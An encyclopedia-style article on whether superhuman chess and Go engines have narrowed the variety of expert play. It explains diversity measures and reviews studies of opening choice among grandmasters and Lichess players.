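# Homogenization of expert play and thought after superhuman engines

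## Engines, openings and how variety is measured

Homogenization of expert play and thought is a fall in the variety of choices across a group of experts. It can happen even while each expert's work improves. One possible cause is that experts study the output of a machine that outperforms them, and many settle on the same moves, phrases or arguments. Researchers have looked for this effect in chess, in Go and in writing with language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Board games offer the cleanest data, because players have kept full records of their games for decades (in Go, for centuries) and because it is fairly clear when machines overtook people. Homogenization also matters for the oversight of AI, since people who learned their judgement from an AI system may share its mistakes when they check an AI system's work.

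### Engines and how players study with them

An engine is a program that plays a board game and scores positions. Chess engines were the first to surpass the best humans. In February 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue lost a six-game match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2. It won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5–2.5, evaluating 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. IBM then retired the machine, so nobody could train with it. Players instead got programs that ran on ordinary PCs. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) write in *Computers and chess masters* that these programs began to rival the world's top players in the late 1990s. By the early 2000s top players were reporting that they could no longer keep up. Stockfish, a free and open-source chess engine, first appeared in November 2008, and its developers still give away each new version.

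Programs took almost two decades longer to beat the best players at Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to enclose more of the board. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, puts the number of possible games at over 94 quadrillion for the first seven moves alone. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 (Scientific American, *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*). In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the top-ranked player in the world, and DeepMind withdrew it from competition (Morris, 2017, *Google's AlphaGo A.I. Retires After Dominating Humanity's Best Players*).

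The gap between engines and human players has since become very large. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often each side will win. Beheim notes that no human Go player has passed 3,900, while DeepMind reported 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without any human games. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. According to an interview that Lantz published in 2026, the engine FineArt gives professionals a head start of two stones, worth 18 or 19 points, in casual online games and still wins around 90% of them.

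For the study of human play, the date when players could run an engine at home matters more than the date of a famous match. AlphaGo was never available to them. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses February 2017 as the dividing line, when the first public AI-powered Go program, Leela, came out. In December 2017, DeepMind published AlphaGo Teach, which covered the 6,000 most popular opening sequences and showed a win rate for each potential move, meaning the engine's estimate of the chance that a side wins from a given position (SiliconANGLE, *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind's champion AI, AlphaGo*, 2017). A change in human play that started in 2016 therefore cannot come from private study with a public Go engine of this strength. It could still come from imitation, because professionals were replaying AlphaGo's games long before they had a comparable program.

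Many professionals now practise with KataGo, an engine by the programmer David Wu, who explains how it works in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a board position and produces a set of plausible next moves and an estimate of how likely each player is to win. A search procedure then plays out the promising moves, runs the network on the resulting positions, and revises the first estimates. The network is stronger with the search than without it, so Wu has the combination play against itself many times, trains the network to predict the stronger play, and repeats the cycle.

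A player sets up a position, or loads a finished game and steps through it, and the engine displays a few candidate moves with a win rate beside each. (Chess engines traditionally give a score in pawns instead.) The display doesn't include an explanation, but the player can try a different move, see how far the number drops, and follow the engine's replies to look for the reason, which may still not become clear.

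It is also easy to read too much into a win rate. A fully solved position is a win, a loss or a draw, and Wu points out that a figure of 70% means the engine is still unsure. Go players call the engine's top recommendation the "blue spot". In a passage quoted in Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4*, Shin Jin-seo, the strongest player of the current generation, warns that real study with AI means imagining and calculating moves beyond the recommended ones. Memorizing the blue spot is easier. If many players do that with engines that all rank moves by the chance of winning, they will tend to memorize the same moves. Choi and colleagues suggest that engines could narrow play in this way.

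### Openings and joseki

The opening is the first phase of a game, in which players largely follow sequences worked out beforehand. In opening preparation, players study the lines they expect to meet, now with engines. In Go, much of the early play happens in the corners, and a standard sequence of moves in one corner is called a joseki. A joseki should leave both sides about equal. If it doesn't, the side that comes off worse learns to avoid it, and the sequence falls out of use. Before engines, players needed a great many games to find out whether a joseki was balanced. Now they can tell at once from the engine's win rate after its last move.

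One joseki, the early 3-3 invasion, shows how quickly players can take up an engine's idea. The 3-3 point lies on the third line from both edges of a corner. A player can invade there to take the corner's territory, but the textbook continuation gives the opponent strong stones facing the rest of the board, so players had long thought the invasion unsuitable for the opening. AlphaGo invaded early anyway and left out some of the textbook exchanges, so the opponent gained less. When *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) described the idea in April 2017, at least one professional had already tried it in an official game. The following month, Ke Jie began a game against AlphaGo by placing a stone on a 3-3 point. *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) called the placement rare among human players and a favourite of the program.

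Copying is easiest in the opening because every game starts from the same position, so players can reuse the moves they have memorized. After a few dozen moves, they have usually reached a position that has never occurred before. Engine study can still improve their general judgement there, but they have to find the move themselves. Consistent with this, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared professional moves with an engine's and found that the improvement after the engine's release was concentrated in the early part of the game.

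Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023), in *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, note that finding the best reply in a chess position once took hours or days and now takes seconds. They also describe a reason to avoid popular lines, which may lead straight into the positions the opponent has prepared best. So a player who fully trusts the engine may still have good reason to avoid its first choice. Because copying is easiest in the opening, a fall in opening variety is weak evidence about variety in the rest of the game.

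### Better, newer and more varied play

"Engines changed how people play" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them often gets used as evidence for another.

Researchers usually measure whether players make better moves by using an engine to compare the win rate after the human's move with the win rate after the engine's preferred move. A smaller loss counts as higher quality. Choi and colleagues (2023) did this for 749,190 professional moves. A player who copies the engine scores well by definition, so "quality went up" and "players moved closer to the engine" are nearly the same finding. The method is still reasonable because engines reliably beat people, but it doesn't distinguish players who understood a move from those who remembered it.

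Players may also produce novelties, which are moves or sequences that do not appear in any earlier recorded game. Shin, Kim and van Opheusden (2023) measured novelty separately from quality in Go and found that the two rose together. But a move counts as a novelty only the first time it is played. Many professionals took up AlphaGo's version of the 3-3 invasion, but only the first added something new to the record of human play. A count of novelties therefore does not measure how many players later adopt each one.

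Diversity describes how evenly a population spreads its choices over the available options, and it can move in the opposite direction from the variety in any one person's play. For example, ten players might each always use a different opening, so that each has a repertoire of one and the group has ten. If they all study with the same engine and switch to the same four openings, used equally often, each player's repertoire grows from one to four while the group's shrinks from ten to four. An observer following one player would correctly conclude that the engine had broadened that player's play, but homogenization refers to the change in the group.

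### Measures of variety

All the common measures of variety use each option's share of the choices players made. If players chose an option N times out of T choices in a year, its share is p = N/T, and the shares of all the options add up to 1.

The simplest measure of concentration is the **top-four share**, the sum of the four largest values of p. It is easy to read, but it ignores everything below fourth place. The **Herfindahl–Hirschman Index**, which economists use to judge how far a few firms dominate a market, takes in the whole list:

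HHI = Σ p²

Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. The index is the chance that two choices picked at random from the year's play are the same. It equals 1 when everyone makes the same choice and 1/n when choices are spread evenly over n options.

That second fact gives a way to turn the index into a more intuitive figure. The reciprocal, 1/HHI, is an effective number: the number of equally popular options that would give the same score as the real, uneven distribution. **Shannon diversity** is another effective number, built on the entropy of information theory:

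D = exp(−Σ p log p)

Here log is the natural logarithm. Beheim explains that Shannon diversity and 1/HHI belong to one family of measures, which differ in how much weight they give to common options. A simple count of the options in use is at one end of the family and weights rare and common options equally. Shannon diversity gives rare options less weight, and 1/HHI gives them less still. Beheim's database of Go games contains 256 distinct pairs of first and second moves, but their Shannon diversity is only 11.1.

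The **Gini coefficient**, familiar from studies of income, measures inequality among the n options on a list:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ| / 2n

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one option out of many has the entire share. It measures only evenness. A population split evenly among ten options has a Gini of 0, and so does one split evenly between two, although the second is far less varied. If the analyst keeps the eight abandoned options on the list with shares of zero, the second population's Gini rises to 0.8. Readers therefore need to know which options the analyst included.

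A made-up example shows how new ideas affect these measures. In year one, players use ten corner patterns, each in 10% of games. By year two, they have replaced five of them with patterns nobody had played before, and the ten shares are 40, 20, 10, 10, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1%.

| Measure | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in use | 10 | 10 |
| Patterns never played before | – | 5 |
| Top-four share | 40% | 80% |
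| Herfindahl–Hirschman Index | 0.10 | 0.228 |
| Effective number, 1/HHI | 10 | 4.4 |
| Shannon diversity | 10 | 6.1 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.53 |

Half the patterns are new, so novelty has risen sharply. Over the same year, every measure of spread has moved toward concentration, and the chance that two randomly picked games share a pattern has risen from one in ten to almost one in four. The number of patterns has not changed. With correct arithmetic, one observer could therefore report a creative boom in year two from the novelties alone, while another could report a collapse of variety from the index alone. The two effective numbers also show different declines in variety because Shannon diversity gives more weight to patterns with small shares, so a report of an "effective number" needs to state its formula.

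These measures each describe a single year. To find how far choices shifted from one year to the next, Beheim uses the **Jensen–Shannon divergence**. Let p be an option's share in the first year, q its share in the second, and m the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

where an option with a share of zero adds nothing to that year's sum. Two identical years give 0. With logarithms to base 2, two years that have no option in common give 1. If the five new patterns in the example hold the five largest shares, the divergence between the years is 0.76. But suppose the newcomers had simply inherited the 10% shares of the patterns they displaced. The divergence would still be 0.5, while the top-four share, the index, both effective numbers and the Gini would all have stayed exactly where they were. A high divergence is evidence of turnover, and turnover can leave diversity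 higher, lower or unchanged.

All of these figures depend on sample size and on what counts as a single option. A small sample misses rare options, so a year with few surviving games will look less varied than it was. To deal with this, Beheim draws 100 games at random from each period, calculates their diversity, and averages the results over 100 such draws. Beheim classifies a game by its first two moves on the whole board, whereas Choi and colleagues classify corner play by the first eight alternating moves in one quadrant. If players kept the same mix of first two moves while their corner sequences converged, the eight-move measure would show a loss of variety but the two-move measure would not.

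## Chess opening preparation among top players

Top chess players have prepared with superhuman engines for more than two decades, longer than any other group of experts. Their openings are therefore an obvious place to look for evidence of whether sharing engines narrows expert play. But these players also have a strong reason to vary their openings, because opponents can prepare for predictable ones.

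Chess notation names each square by a letter and a number. 1.e4 means that White starts by pushing the pawn in front of the king two squares, and 1.d4 means the same for the pawn in front of the queen. Black's two most popular replies to 1.e4 are 1...e5, which mirrors it, and 1...c5, the Sicilian Defence.

### How players prepare

A grandmaster and a small team of analysts begin preparing by going through the opponent's past games, noting which positions keep coming up, and choosing a line that the opponent will probably allow. Vladimir Kramnik did this before his 2000 world championship match against Garry Kasparov. He chose the Berlin Defence, a branch of 1.e4 e5 in which the players often exchange queens early and go straight to an endgame. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020), which he co-wrote, Kramnik recalls that engines of the 1990s scored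 this endgame at around +1, about a pawn in White's favour. He disagreed with that evaluation, thought the opening was a good choice against Kasparov's style, and won the title with it.

The team then looks for an idea that the opponent has probably not checked. The opponent's engine lists much the same candidate moves, so the top one rarely surprises anyone. A move further down may score slightly worse and still give the opponent a difficult problem. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* describes moves that are weak only if the opponent finds the single good reply. The team works through the replies a human would plausibly consider and makes sure the player can accept the resulting positions.

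Next, the player memorises the analysis, because the rules ban engines during play. The amount to remember grows quickly. If the opponent has three plausible replies at each of the next five turns, the player has to prepare for 243 sequences (3⁵). Forcing lines, which leave the opponent few sensible replies, require much less memorisation. According to TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory.

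Finally, the player has to judge how long the opponent will stay in known positions. Some professional games end while both sides are still following their home preparation. More often, one player deviates and the other has to start thinking in a position that an engine recommended. In *When machines take over*, Anicker (2025) studied 271 hours of transcribed commentary from eleven top tournaments between 2013 and 2024. At the 2024 world championship, one speaker called the disconnect between a player's computer preparation and their own understanding "terrible". Anicker adds that players often make mistakes soon after an opponent leaves the engine's best line.

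### Shared verdicts and surprise

Everyone can run the same engines, so everyone gets roughly the same evaluation of an opening. Anicker points out that chess once had rival schools with different principles of good play, and argues that only one school is left, in which players learn from engines. Evaluations change as engines improve, as they did for the Berlin, but at any given time they are close to common knowledge. If a line's score drops, all the professionals can see it and may abandon the line together. This should push them toward a small number of sound openings.

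The value of surprise works against homogenization. Anicker mentions a French grandmaster whose opponent played a computer-prepared piece sacrifice 18 moves into the grandmaster's favourite opening. Some players respond to this danger by preparing even more deeply. Others deliberately choose a slightly inferior early move so that both sides have to think for themselves.

Playing a second-best move to surprise an opponent can reduce a player's winning chances only slightly. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the formula that the chess site Lichess uses to convert engine scores into winning chances. By that formula, a player who gives up a 0.3-pawn advantage for an equal position goes from 52.8% to 50%. The surprise is therefore worth playing if the opponent's mistakes gain the player more than 2.8 percentage points. The formula isn't specific to elite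 games, so these figures are only a rough guide.

An engine's score doesn't include the chance that a particular human will make a mistake, so players have to estimate that themselves. Engine training may not teach them how. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used the staggered spread of early chess computers to study their effect on players. The computers improved people's play by substituting for scarce human training partners, but players who trained with them didn't encounter idiosyncratic human mistakes.

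A surprise move also soon stops working, because after the game anyone can use an engine to find the best reply. Players who rely on surprise therefore have to keep finding new moves, but the group's play becomes more varied only if they switch to different sidelines and don't all copy the latest one that worked.

### How opening moves spread

*Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* tests whether players really do favour rarer moves. Its introduction gives a total of 3.2 million games from 1971 to 2019 (the data section says 3.45 million), by players rated 2000 or higher. The model assumes that players look at the previous year's games and copy from them. Suppose a position came up N times in a year and players chose move i in xᵢ of those games. The move's expected share in the following year is proportional to

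xᵢ · fᵢ(xᵢ/N) · exp(βᵢ · yᵢ)

The function f allows a move's current popularity to raise or lower its future share. The term y consists of the move's average result among all players, its average result among the top 50, and its popularity among the top 50. The β coefficients measure how much each of these matters. If players copied moves at random, f would be the same for every move, β would be zero, and the expected shares would not change.

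The authors fitted the model to three positions, using data from 1980 onward. After 1.d4, Black's two main replies are 1...d5 and 1...Nf6. Players favored each reply more when it was rarer, as expected if they want to avoid common choices. The effect was small, at most 1.9 percentage points away from random copying, and the evidence for it comes from one slow swing, in which 1...d5 gained ground until about 2005 and then lost it while 1...Nf6 did the opposite. A change in fashion for some unrelated reason could produce much the same pattern, and the authors accept that drift or a change in general strategy can cause gradual shifts.

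The Najdorf, a branch of the Sicilian, gave a different result. On move six, White can push the pawn at the edge of the board one square, to h3. At every level of popularity, players chose this move more often than random copying would predict, and its growth followed its results among the top 50 players. The study links the move's rise to engines, which introduced similar pawn moves in many positions. Top players often have teams to study engine suggestions, so they may have adopted h3 first, with other players following. The model can't distinguish followers who copied a grandmaster from those who saw the grandmaster's game and then checked the move with their own engine.

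An engine's idea can spread through the whole population of players and still leave a position with more variety than before. White already had several popular sixth moves in the Najdorf, and the engine idea h3 added another, while an older one, f4, faded.

In the third position, from the Caro-Kann Defence (1.e4 c6), the change looks more like narrowing. White can exchange pawns on d5 or push a pawn to e5. The exchange became less common, partly because players were getting poor results with it. Engines also rate the push more highly, so the data can't show how much engines contributed to the decline.

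### Opening shares since 1850

Olson's *How chess openings rose and fell, 1850 to 2026* charts 1.2 million tournament games. The data include every recorded game before 1970 and, after that, only games in which both players were rated at least 2400. These later players are strong, but most are well below the elite, whose tournaments mostly involve players rated above 2700.

White's first move has not become less varied in the engine era. In the 1860s, White opened with 1.e4 in 93% of games. By the 1930s that share had dropped to 33%, and 1.d4 had reached 52%. Since the 1970s the shares have been fairly stable, at about 43% for 1.e4, 37% for 1.d4, 11% for 1.Nf3 and 7% for 1.c4. The effective number of first moves (1/HHI) calculated from these shares rose from a little under 1.2 in the 1860s to about 2.5 in the 1930s and just under 3 since the 1970s.

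The largest changes in opening choice came well before engines. In the 1900s, Black answered 1.d4 with 1...Nf6 in under 3% of games. By the 1920s, when a new school of players was arguing for attacking the centre from a distance, the figure was over half. Players could therefore shift toward the same openings with a few influential books and no engines.

Black's replies to 1.e4 have changed more during the engine era. In the 1860s, Black answered 1.e4 with 1...e5 in about 85% of games. That share fell to around 20% by the 1990s, then recovered to nearly 40% by the 2020s. Olson attributes the recovery to engines, which made solid lines such as the Berlin respectable again.

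Kramnik's account complicates this explanation. The Berlin came back at the top level because a human trusted a position that the engines of the time gave a poor score. Modern engines assess most of the resulting positions as equal, which probably helped keep the opening popular after its revival.

The return of 1...e5 revived an old opening but seems to have somewhat reduced variety in Black's first move against 1.e4. The Sicilian has stayed at roughly 40 to 50% of 1.e4 games since the 1960s, so the two replies together must have risen from about 60–70% of these games in the 1990s to nearly 80–90% in the 2020s. All other replies, including the Caro-Kann, shared the rest. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, and Olson doesn't report a diversity index. The calculation also doesn't cover variety later in the opening, where Olson thinks players now look for new ideas, while still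 starting in the same few ways.

### Play after the opening

Bilalić and colleagues studied play beyond the opening. For each year from 1985 to 2021, they took the world's top 20 players, the top 20 under 20 and the top 20 over 65, and compared their moves with those of the engine Stockfish 16. The dataset, which also included the opponents' moves, contained over 11.6 million decisions. They left out the first ten moves, which are mostly established theory at this level, and everything after move 60.

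The top players improved fairly steadily over the four decades. Their accuracy rose along with the strength of the best available engine, with a correlation of 0.75. This is weaker evidence that engines improved their play than it sounds, because any two things that increase over 40 years tend to correlate. Only the juniors showed a clear jump in accuracy linked to a technological change, around 1999, when PCs, strong engines and the internet had become widely available. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s brought no jump among the top players. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the older engines were already so far ahead of humans that a stronger one made little difference to training.

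Most of these measures concern quality, but the share of moves that exactly match the engine's first choice bears on homogenization. If two players both match the engine more often, they will usually match each other more often too. Among the top 20, this share rose by only about 2 percentage points between 1995 and 2010, so whatever happened in the opening, elite players did not start choosing the engine's move throughout the game. Even this small rise may include some memorised play, since preparation often continues well past move ten.

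Measures of accuracy can miss changes in style, as the games of Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, show. In 2019 Carlsen said he had become a very different player under the influence of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program. He began to sacrifice pieces for long-term advantages more often, and went 125 games without a loss between 2018 and 2020. Yet his accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was slightly below its peak in the early 2010s. If many players had followed AlphaZero in the same way, their styles could have converged without much effect on their accuracy.

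Accuracy dropped in 2020 and 2021 among both the top players and the juniors. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that shorter time limits or the pandemic might be responsible. Anicker thinks the most likely reason is that players were deliberately leaving well-explored engine lines to confuse their opponents. Checking whether the extra inaccuracy came soon after the opening would help test Anicker's explanation, but the published figures average over whole games.

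### How narrow are an engine's own openings?

If engines recommended only a handful of openings, players who followed them would have little room to differ. Tomašev and colleagues provide a way to check whether AlphaZero's preferences are this narrow. Before AlphaZero searches, its neural network assigns a probability to every legal move. The researchers sampled 10,000 opening sequences from these probabilities and calculated their entropy over 20 plies (ten turns by each player). Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of sequences, as with Shannon diversity. The twentieth root of that number is roughly the number of equally likely options per turn.

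| Rules and starting point | Entropy | Effective number of sequences | Options per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 28.58 | 2.58 × 10¹² | 4.2 |
| Ordinary chess, after 1.e4 | 23.72 | 2.00 × 10¹⁰ | 3.3 |
| Ordinary chess, after 1.Nf3 | 29.54 | 6.75 × 10¹² | 4.4 |
| No castling | 27.65 | 1.02 × 10¹² | 4.0 |
| No castling, after 1.e4 | 27.42 | 8.10 × 10¹¹ | 3.9 |
| Pawns move one square only | 38.95 | 8.24 × 10¹⁶ | 7.0 |
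| Ordinary chess, all legal moves equally likely | 64.96 | 1.63 × 10²⁸ | 25.7 |

An average of about four options per turn is a small fraction of the legal moves, but it still allows trillions of openings. AlphaZero gives its favourite first move, 1.d4, a probability of 38%, while human masters play 1.e4 in 43% of games. The network's choices are therefore not obviously narrower than people's, at least on the first move.

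AlphaZero's opening play is much narrower after 1.e4 than after 1.Nf3, with an effective number of move sequences over 300 times smaller. The main reason is the Berlin Defence, which AlphaZero strongly favours for Black. One well-known drawish line in the Berlin, 11 moves long, appears as a spike in the distribution of sequences. White's main reply in the Berlin is to castle, a special move that takes the king to safety. When researchers trained AlphaZero on a version of chess without castling, this line disappeared and the effective number of sequences after 1.e4 grew about fortyfold.

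If many players choose the Berlin, they may all be following the same program, or the rules of chess may give Black one very reliable defence that strong players might have settled on anyway, as Kramnik did. Chess variants with altered rules also suggest that the rules limit the choice of openings. Variants in which one side wins more often tend to have fewer playable openings, probably because they demand more precise play. Some of the narrowness therefore comes from the game itself, but some may come from a particular program, since researchers can also train versions of AlphaZero to differ from one another.

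The table probably overstates the variety a player sees on screen. The network's probabilities are only initial estimates, and the researchers added randomness during training to encourage exploration. Once AlphaZero has searched, it almost always plays the same move under the same settings. A player who wants variety has to ask for the second or fifth choice.

### What players say

No published study appears to have measured whether elite players' openings or middlegames became more or less diverse after engines arrived. For openings, such a study would calculate a diversity index for top players' move sequences each year, at several depths, with the same number of games in each sample. *Chess as a Model for Strategic Adaptation to AI* (Oulkeroglou, 2024), a thesis at the Rotterdam School of Management, is about opening diversity, but its catalogue record lists no findings.

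Even a clear trend would leave its cause uncertain. Online databases spread at about the same time as strong engines, and they let players copy each other's openings with or without an engine. Experience also narrows individual repertoires. *Quantifying human performance in chess* (Chowdhary, Iacopini and Battiston, 2022) analysed 123 million Lichess games and found that experts repeat their main openings more than beginners do, and that players specialise more as their careers go on. The experts still met a wider range of replies and variations. The study didn't measure the effect of engines. Causal evidence on engine feedback exists for ordinary online players, but it may not apply to elite players, who have far more reason to hide their plans.

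Players' views of engines are divided. Vincent Keymer, a top-20 grandmaster whom Anicker cites, says that humans can no longer correct engines and that historical games are too inaccurate to be relevant to current practice. A commentator at the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title, was more cheerful and thanked the "silicon overlords" for "so many new avenues". Both could be right, because engines have made players less willing to dismiss strange-looking moves and have also become the final authority on whether those moves work. Advancing pawns at the edge of the board, as AlphaZero often did, quickly went from an oddity to common practice among grandmasters.

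Frisoni and colleagues surveyed 50 people, most of them players at a university tournament in Bologna. Sixty percent agreed that heavy reliance on AI has flattened differences in style, and all agreed that surprise and variability remain crucial when humans play each other. Asked whether modern elite grandmasters still have a dominant style, 61% said yes and 13% said no.

The 60% figure deserves some caution. The respondents were strong players but not elite ones, so they were mostly judging other people's chess. The questionnaire also described the worry about homogenization at some length just before asking about it, which could have encouraged agreement. When asked to name the dominant style of ten leading grandmasters, the same respondents largely agreed on only four of them. That might mean that styles have converged, or that four broad style labels don't describe top players well.

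### Freestyle chess

Some players and organisers have responded to engine preparation by changing the game. Freestyle chess, also known as Fischer Random or Chess960, keeps the ordinary moves but draws the starting arrangement of the back-row pieces by lot from 960 possibilities. Preparing for all of them as thoroughly as for ordinary chess would mean learning 960 times as much. Kramnik has promoted another change, chess without castling. Two grandmasters played the first match under those rules in December 2019, and 89% of games at a no-castling tournament in Chennai the following month had a winner.

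Online platforms use Fischer Random, also called freestyle chess, partly for commercial reasons. According to Anicker, games without opening preparation contain more mistakes and are more fun to watch, while the international federation, FIDE, has kept to more conventional formats. Freestyle chess had not replaced engine preparation by 2026, when TechSpot still described engines as non-negotiable for every serious player.

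Freestyle chess draws the starting position by lot, so players can't rely on memorised sequences but still have the judgement they have built up through years of engine study. Comparing Freestyle games with ordinary ones can therefore help show how much memorisation contributes to similar play. If the same grandmasters choose equally similar moves in both, memorised lines cannot be the main cause of the similarity. If their moves vary more in Freestyle, much of the similarity in ordinary chess probably comes from prepared openings.

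## Engine feedback and opening choice on Lichess

The most direct attempt to show that engine study narrows opening choice is *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024), which studied 52,000 ordinary players over more than five years on Lichess. Lichess is a free, non-profit site where people play more than 90 million games a month. After a game, a player can request a review by the engine Stockfish. The review shows how much advantage each move gained or lost and which move the engine rates highest.

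The effect of engine reviews on opening choice is hard to measure because players decide whether to ask for a review. Keen players ask for more reviews, and they probably choose different openings from casual players anyway.

Lichess shows whether a game has been reviewed, but not who requested the review. Riedl and Bogert therefore used only rated games between a person and a bot (a program with its own Lichess account), since the person almost certainly requested any review. They collected up to 50 such games per person, 403,010 in total, with an average of fewer than eight per player. Players requested reviews for about 15% of these games, and 71% of players never requested one. Players were about twice as likely to request a review after a win (21%) as after a loss (11%).

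### Repeated openings

Riedl and Bogert first grouped players by their number of past reviews and measured how varied the openings were within each group. Groups with more reviews played less varied openings, with a correlation of −0.59.

Each data point in this correlation is a group of players, and the reported p-value implies there were only about 50 groups. Averaging over a group removes most of the differences between individuals, so the correlation can be strong even if the number of reviews is a poor predictor of what any one player will do. The groups also differ in experience and size. Someone with 40 reviews must have played at least 40 games against bots, and Chowdhary and colleagues found that experienced players repeat their main openings more often. Few people had that many reviews, so sample size may also account for some of the difference.

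The individual-level analysis avoids some of these problems by comparing each player with the same player at other times. It asks whether a player's opening matches one from any of their previous five games, using a standard catalogue that gives each opening a three-character code. If P is the probability of a match, the fitted model is

log(P / (1 − P)) = 0.04 · log(reviews + 0.5) + other terms

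The other terms include experience, rating and the strength of the bot. The coefficient of 0.04 is statistically significant (p = 0.028) but small. Going from no reviews to ten would raise a 50% chance of repeating an opening to about 53%. For a player one standard deviation (about 300 rating points) stronger than average, the coefficient is about 0.06 and the chance would rise to between 54% and 55%. Riedl and Bogert point out that the effect should not be larger among stronger players if it came only from beginners learning the standard openings.

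Engine feedback seems to be associated with narrower personal repertoires, but winning could explain some of this. Players ask for reviews more often after wins, and they have an obvious reason to repeat an opening they have just used to beat a bot. The model controls for rating but not for recent results. Players might also have serious phases when they both review their games and practise one opening, and comparing each player with themselves doesn't remove that effect.

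Narrower repertoires make the whole group less varied only if people specialise in the same openings. The comparison between groups suggests they do, but it can't show that reviews are the reason.

### Reviews and skill

Players who used reviews got better, but Riedl and Bogert conclude that the reviews were not the cause. They used a control function, a method in which a first model predicts players' choice to seek feedback. The part of that choice it fails to predict may reflect unmeasured factors, such as a burst of motivation, so a second model controls for that part when estimating the effect of reviews on performance. With this correction, reviews had no average effect on skill. In an earlier version of the paper, they had concluded that reviewing losses helped players and reviewing wins hurt them.

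Riedl and Bogert still find that access to reviews widens the gap between strong and weak players, because strong players use them more often and more productively. But Knowledge at Wharton's *How Much Can AI Improve Human Performance?* describes research on more than 20,000 tournament players in which early chess computers helped weaker players more than strong ones. The two results may be compatible, because players mainly used those computers as practice opponents and had to find their own moves, whereas a player can click through a review without finding any.

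Free access to help can also encourage people to rely on it. INSEAD Knowledge describes chess students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked. Their requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 by week 12. Students whose access the system regulated improved steadily and eventually caught up with those who had free access.

The fall in variety might only mean that players are giving up bad openings. Riedl and Bogert say they can't fully rule this out, but argue that it isn't the full explanation because the fall is concentrated among players exposed to engine feedback. The lack of an average gain in skill is also evidence against this explanation, but it is weak. They measured skill by the accuracy of moves over a whole game, which might not reflect a slightly better choice of opening.

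A narrower repertoire might slow a player's progress. Mattar, Ma and Griffiths analysed 1,873 Lichess players, each with hundreds to thousands of games, and found that those who met more diverse opening positions improved more. This finding is also a correlation, and curious players may both explore more and learn faster.

### Site updates as natural experiments

Riedl and Bogert used changes to the site to get closer to identifying cause and effect. They calculated a daily index of opening diversity from November 27, 2020 to June 9, 2023. They repeatedly sampled 100 games, as Beheim did, so that days with more games wouldn't look more diverse just because of their volume.

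Riedl and Bogert classed 24 of Lichess's 42 major updates in this period as related to the analysis feature and 18 as unrelated. They compared the 15 days before each update with the 15 days after. Most players don't know when an update is coming, so they are unlikely to change their openings in anticipation. This makes the update a plausible cause of any drop in variety just after it. The unrelated updates control for the effects of any site change, such as a rush of returning players. In the current version of the paper, they also treat 100 placebo dates as if they were update dates, to check how much the index moves anyway.

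After analysis-related updates, diversity was 0.14 standard deviations lower (p = 0.043). With 30-day windows before and after the updates, the drop was 0.27. After unrelated updates, diversity rose by 0.19.

A change of 0.14 standard deviations is too small for anyone browsing the site's games to notice. If daily diversity follows a bell curve, this change would move an otherwise average day to about the 44th percentile, and the 30-day estimate would put it at about the 39th.

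### How far to trust the update result

The rise after unrelated updates is the most worrying of these results. Riedl and Bogert expected those updates to have no effect, yet the estimated rise is larger than the fall they attribute to engine feedback. If the rise is real, updates can affect opening choice in ways unrelated to reviews, and analysis-related updates might do so too. If it is noise, then noise can produce shifts larger than the main result. The earlier version of the paper had the same problem, since 0.12 of the 0.28 gap (p = 0.005) it found between the two kinds of update came from a rise after the unrelated ones.

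The comparison windows also overlap, because each covers about 30 days and the 42 updates in 924 days came every 22 days on average. According to Lichess' *Changelog (2020)* (2020), the site moved its review software, Fishnet, to a stronger version of Stockfish on November 30, 2020. On December 16 it upgraded the engine on its analysis board, where players can explore positions. If both count among the 42, December 1–15 is the "after" period for the first update and the "before" period for the second. Any drop caused by the first would then lower the baseline for the second.

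Overlap is worse with 30-day windows, which will usually contain at least two other updates. The larger estimate of −0.27 therefore provides little independent support for the smaller one. Because of the overlap, the analysis also counts the same days several times, so there is less separate evidence than the number of comparisons suggests. The main p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and a modest correction for any of these problems could push it above. Given these problems and the rise after unrelated updates, the results suggest a causal effect but don't demonstrate it.

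The study's method of sorting updates is a smaller problem. Riedl and Bogert classed an update as analysis-related if its release notes contained the word "analysis". By that rule, a December 30, 2020 entry announcing a new version of Fishnet would count as unrelated, because it never uses the word. The rule also treats better and worse access alike. In November 2020, Lichess cut the number of reviews a user could request to 25 a day, and in December it raised the limit to 30. Both notes mention analysis, so both updates would count as related, though neither can have mattered much to players who averaged 1.2 reviews in total. Sorting errors like these usually make two groups look more alike, so they would tend to hide a real effect. They give little reason to doubt the drop, but they make it hard to know which site changes produced it.

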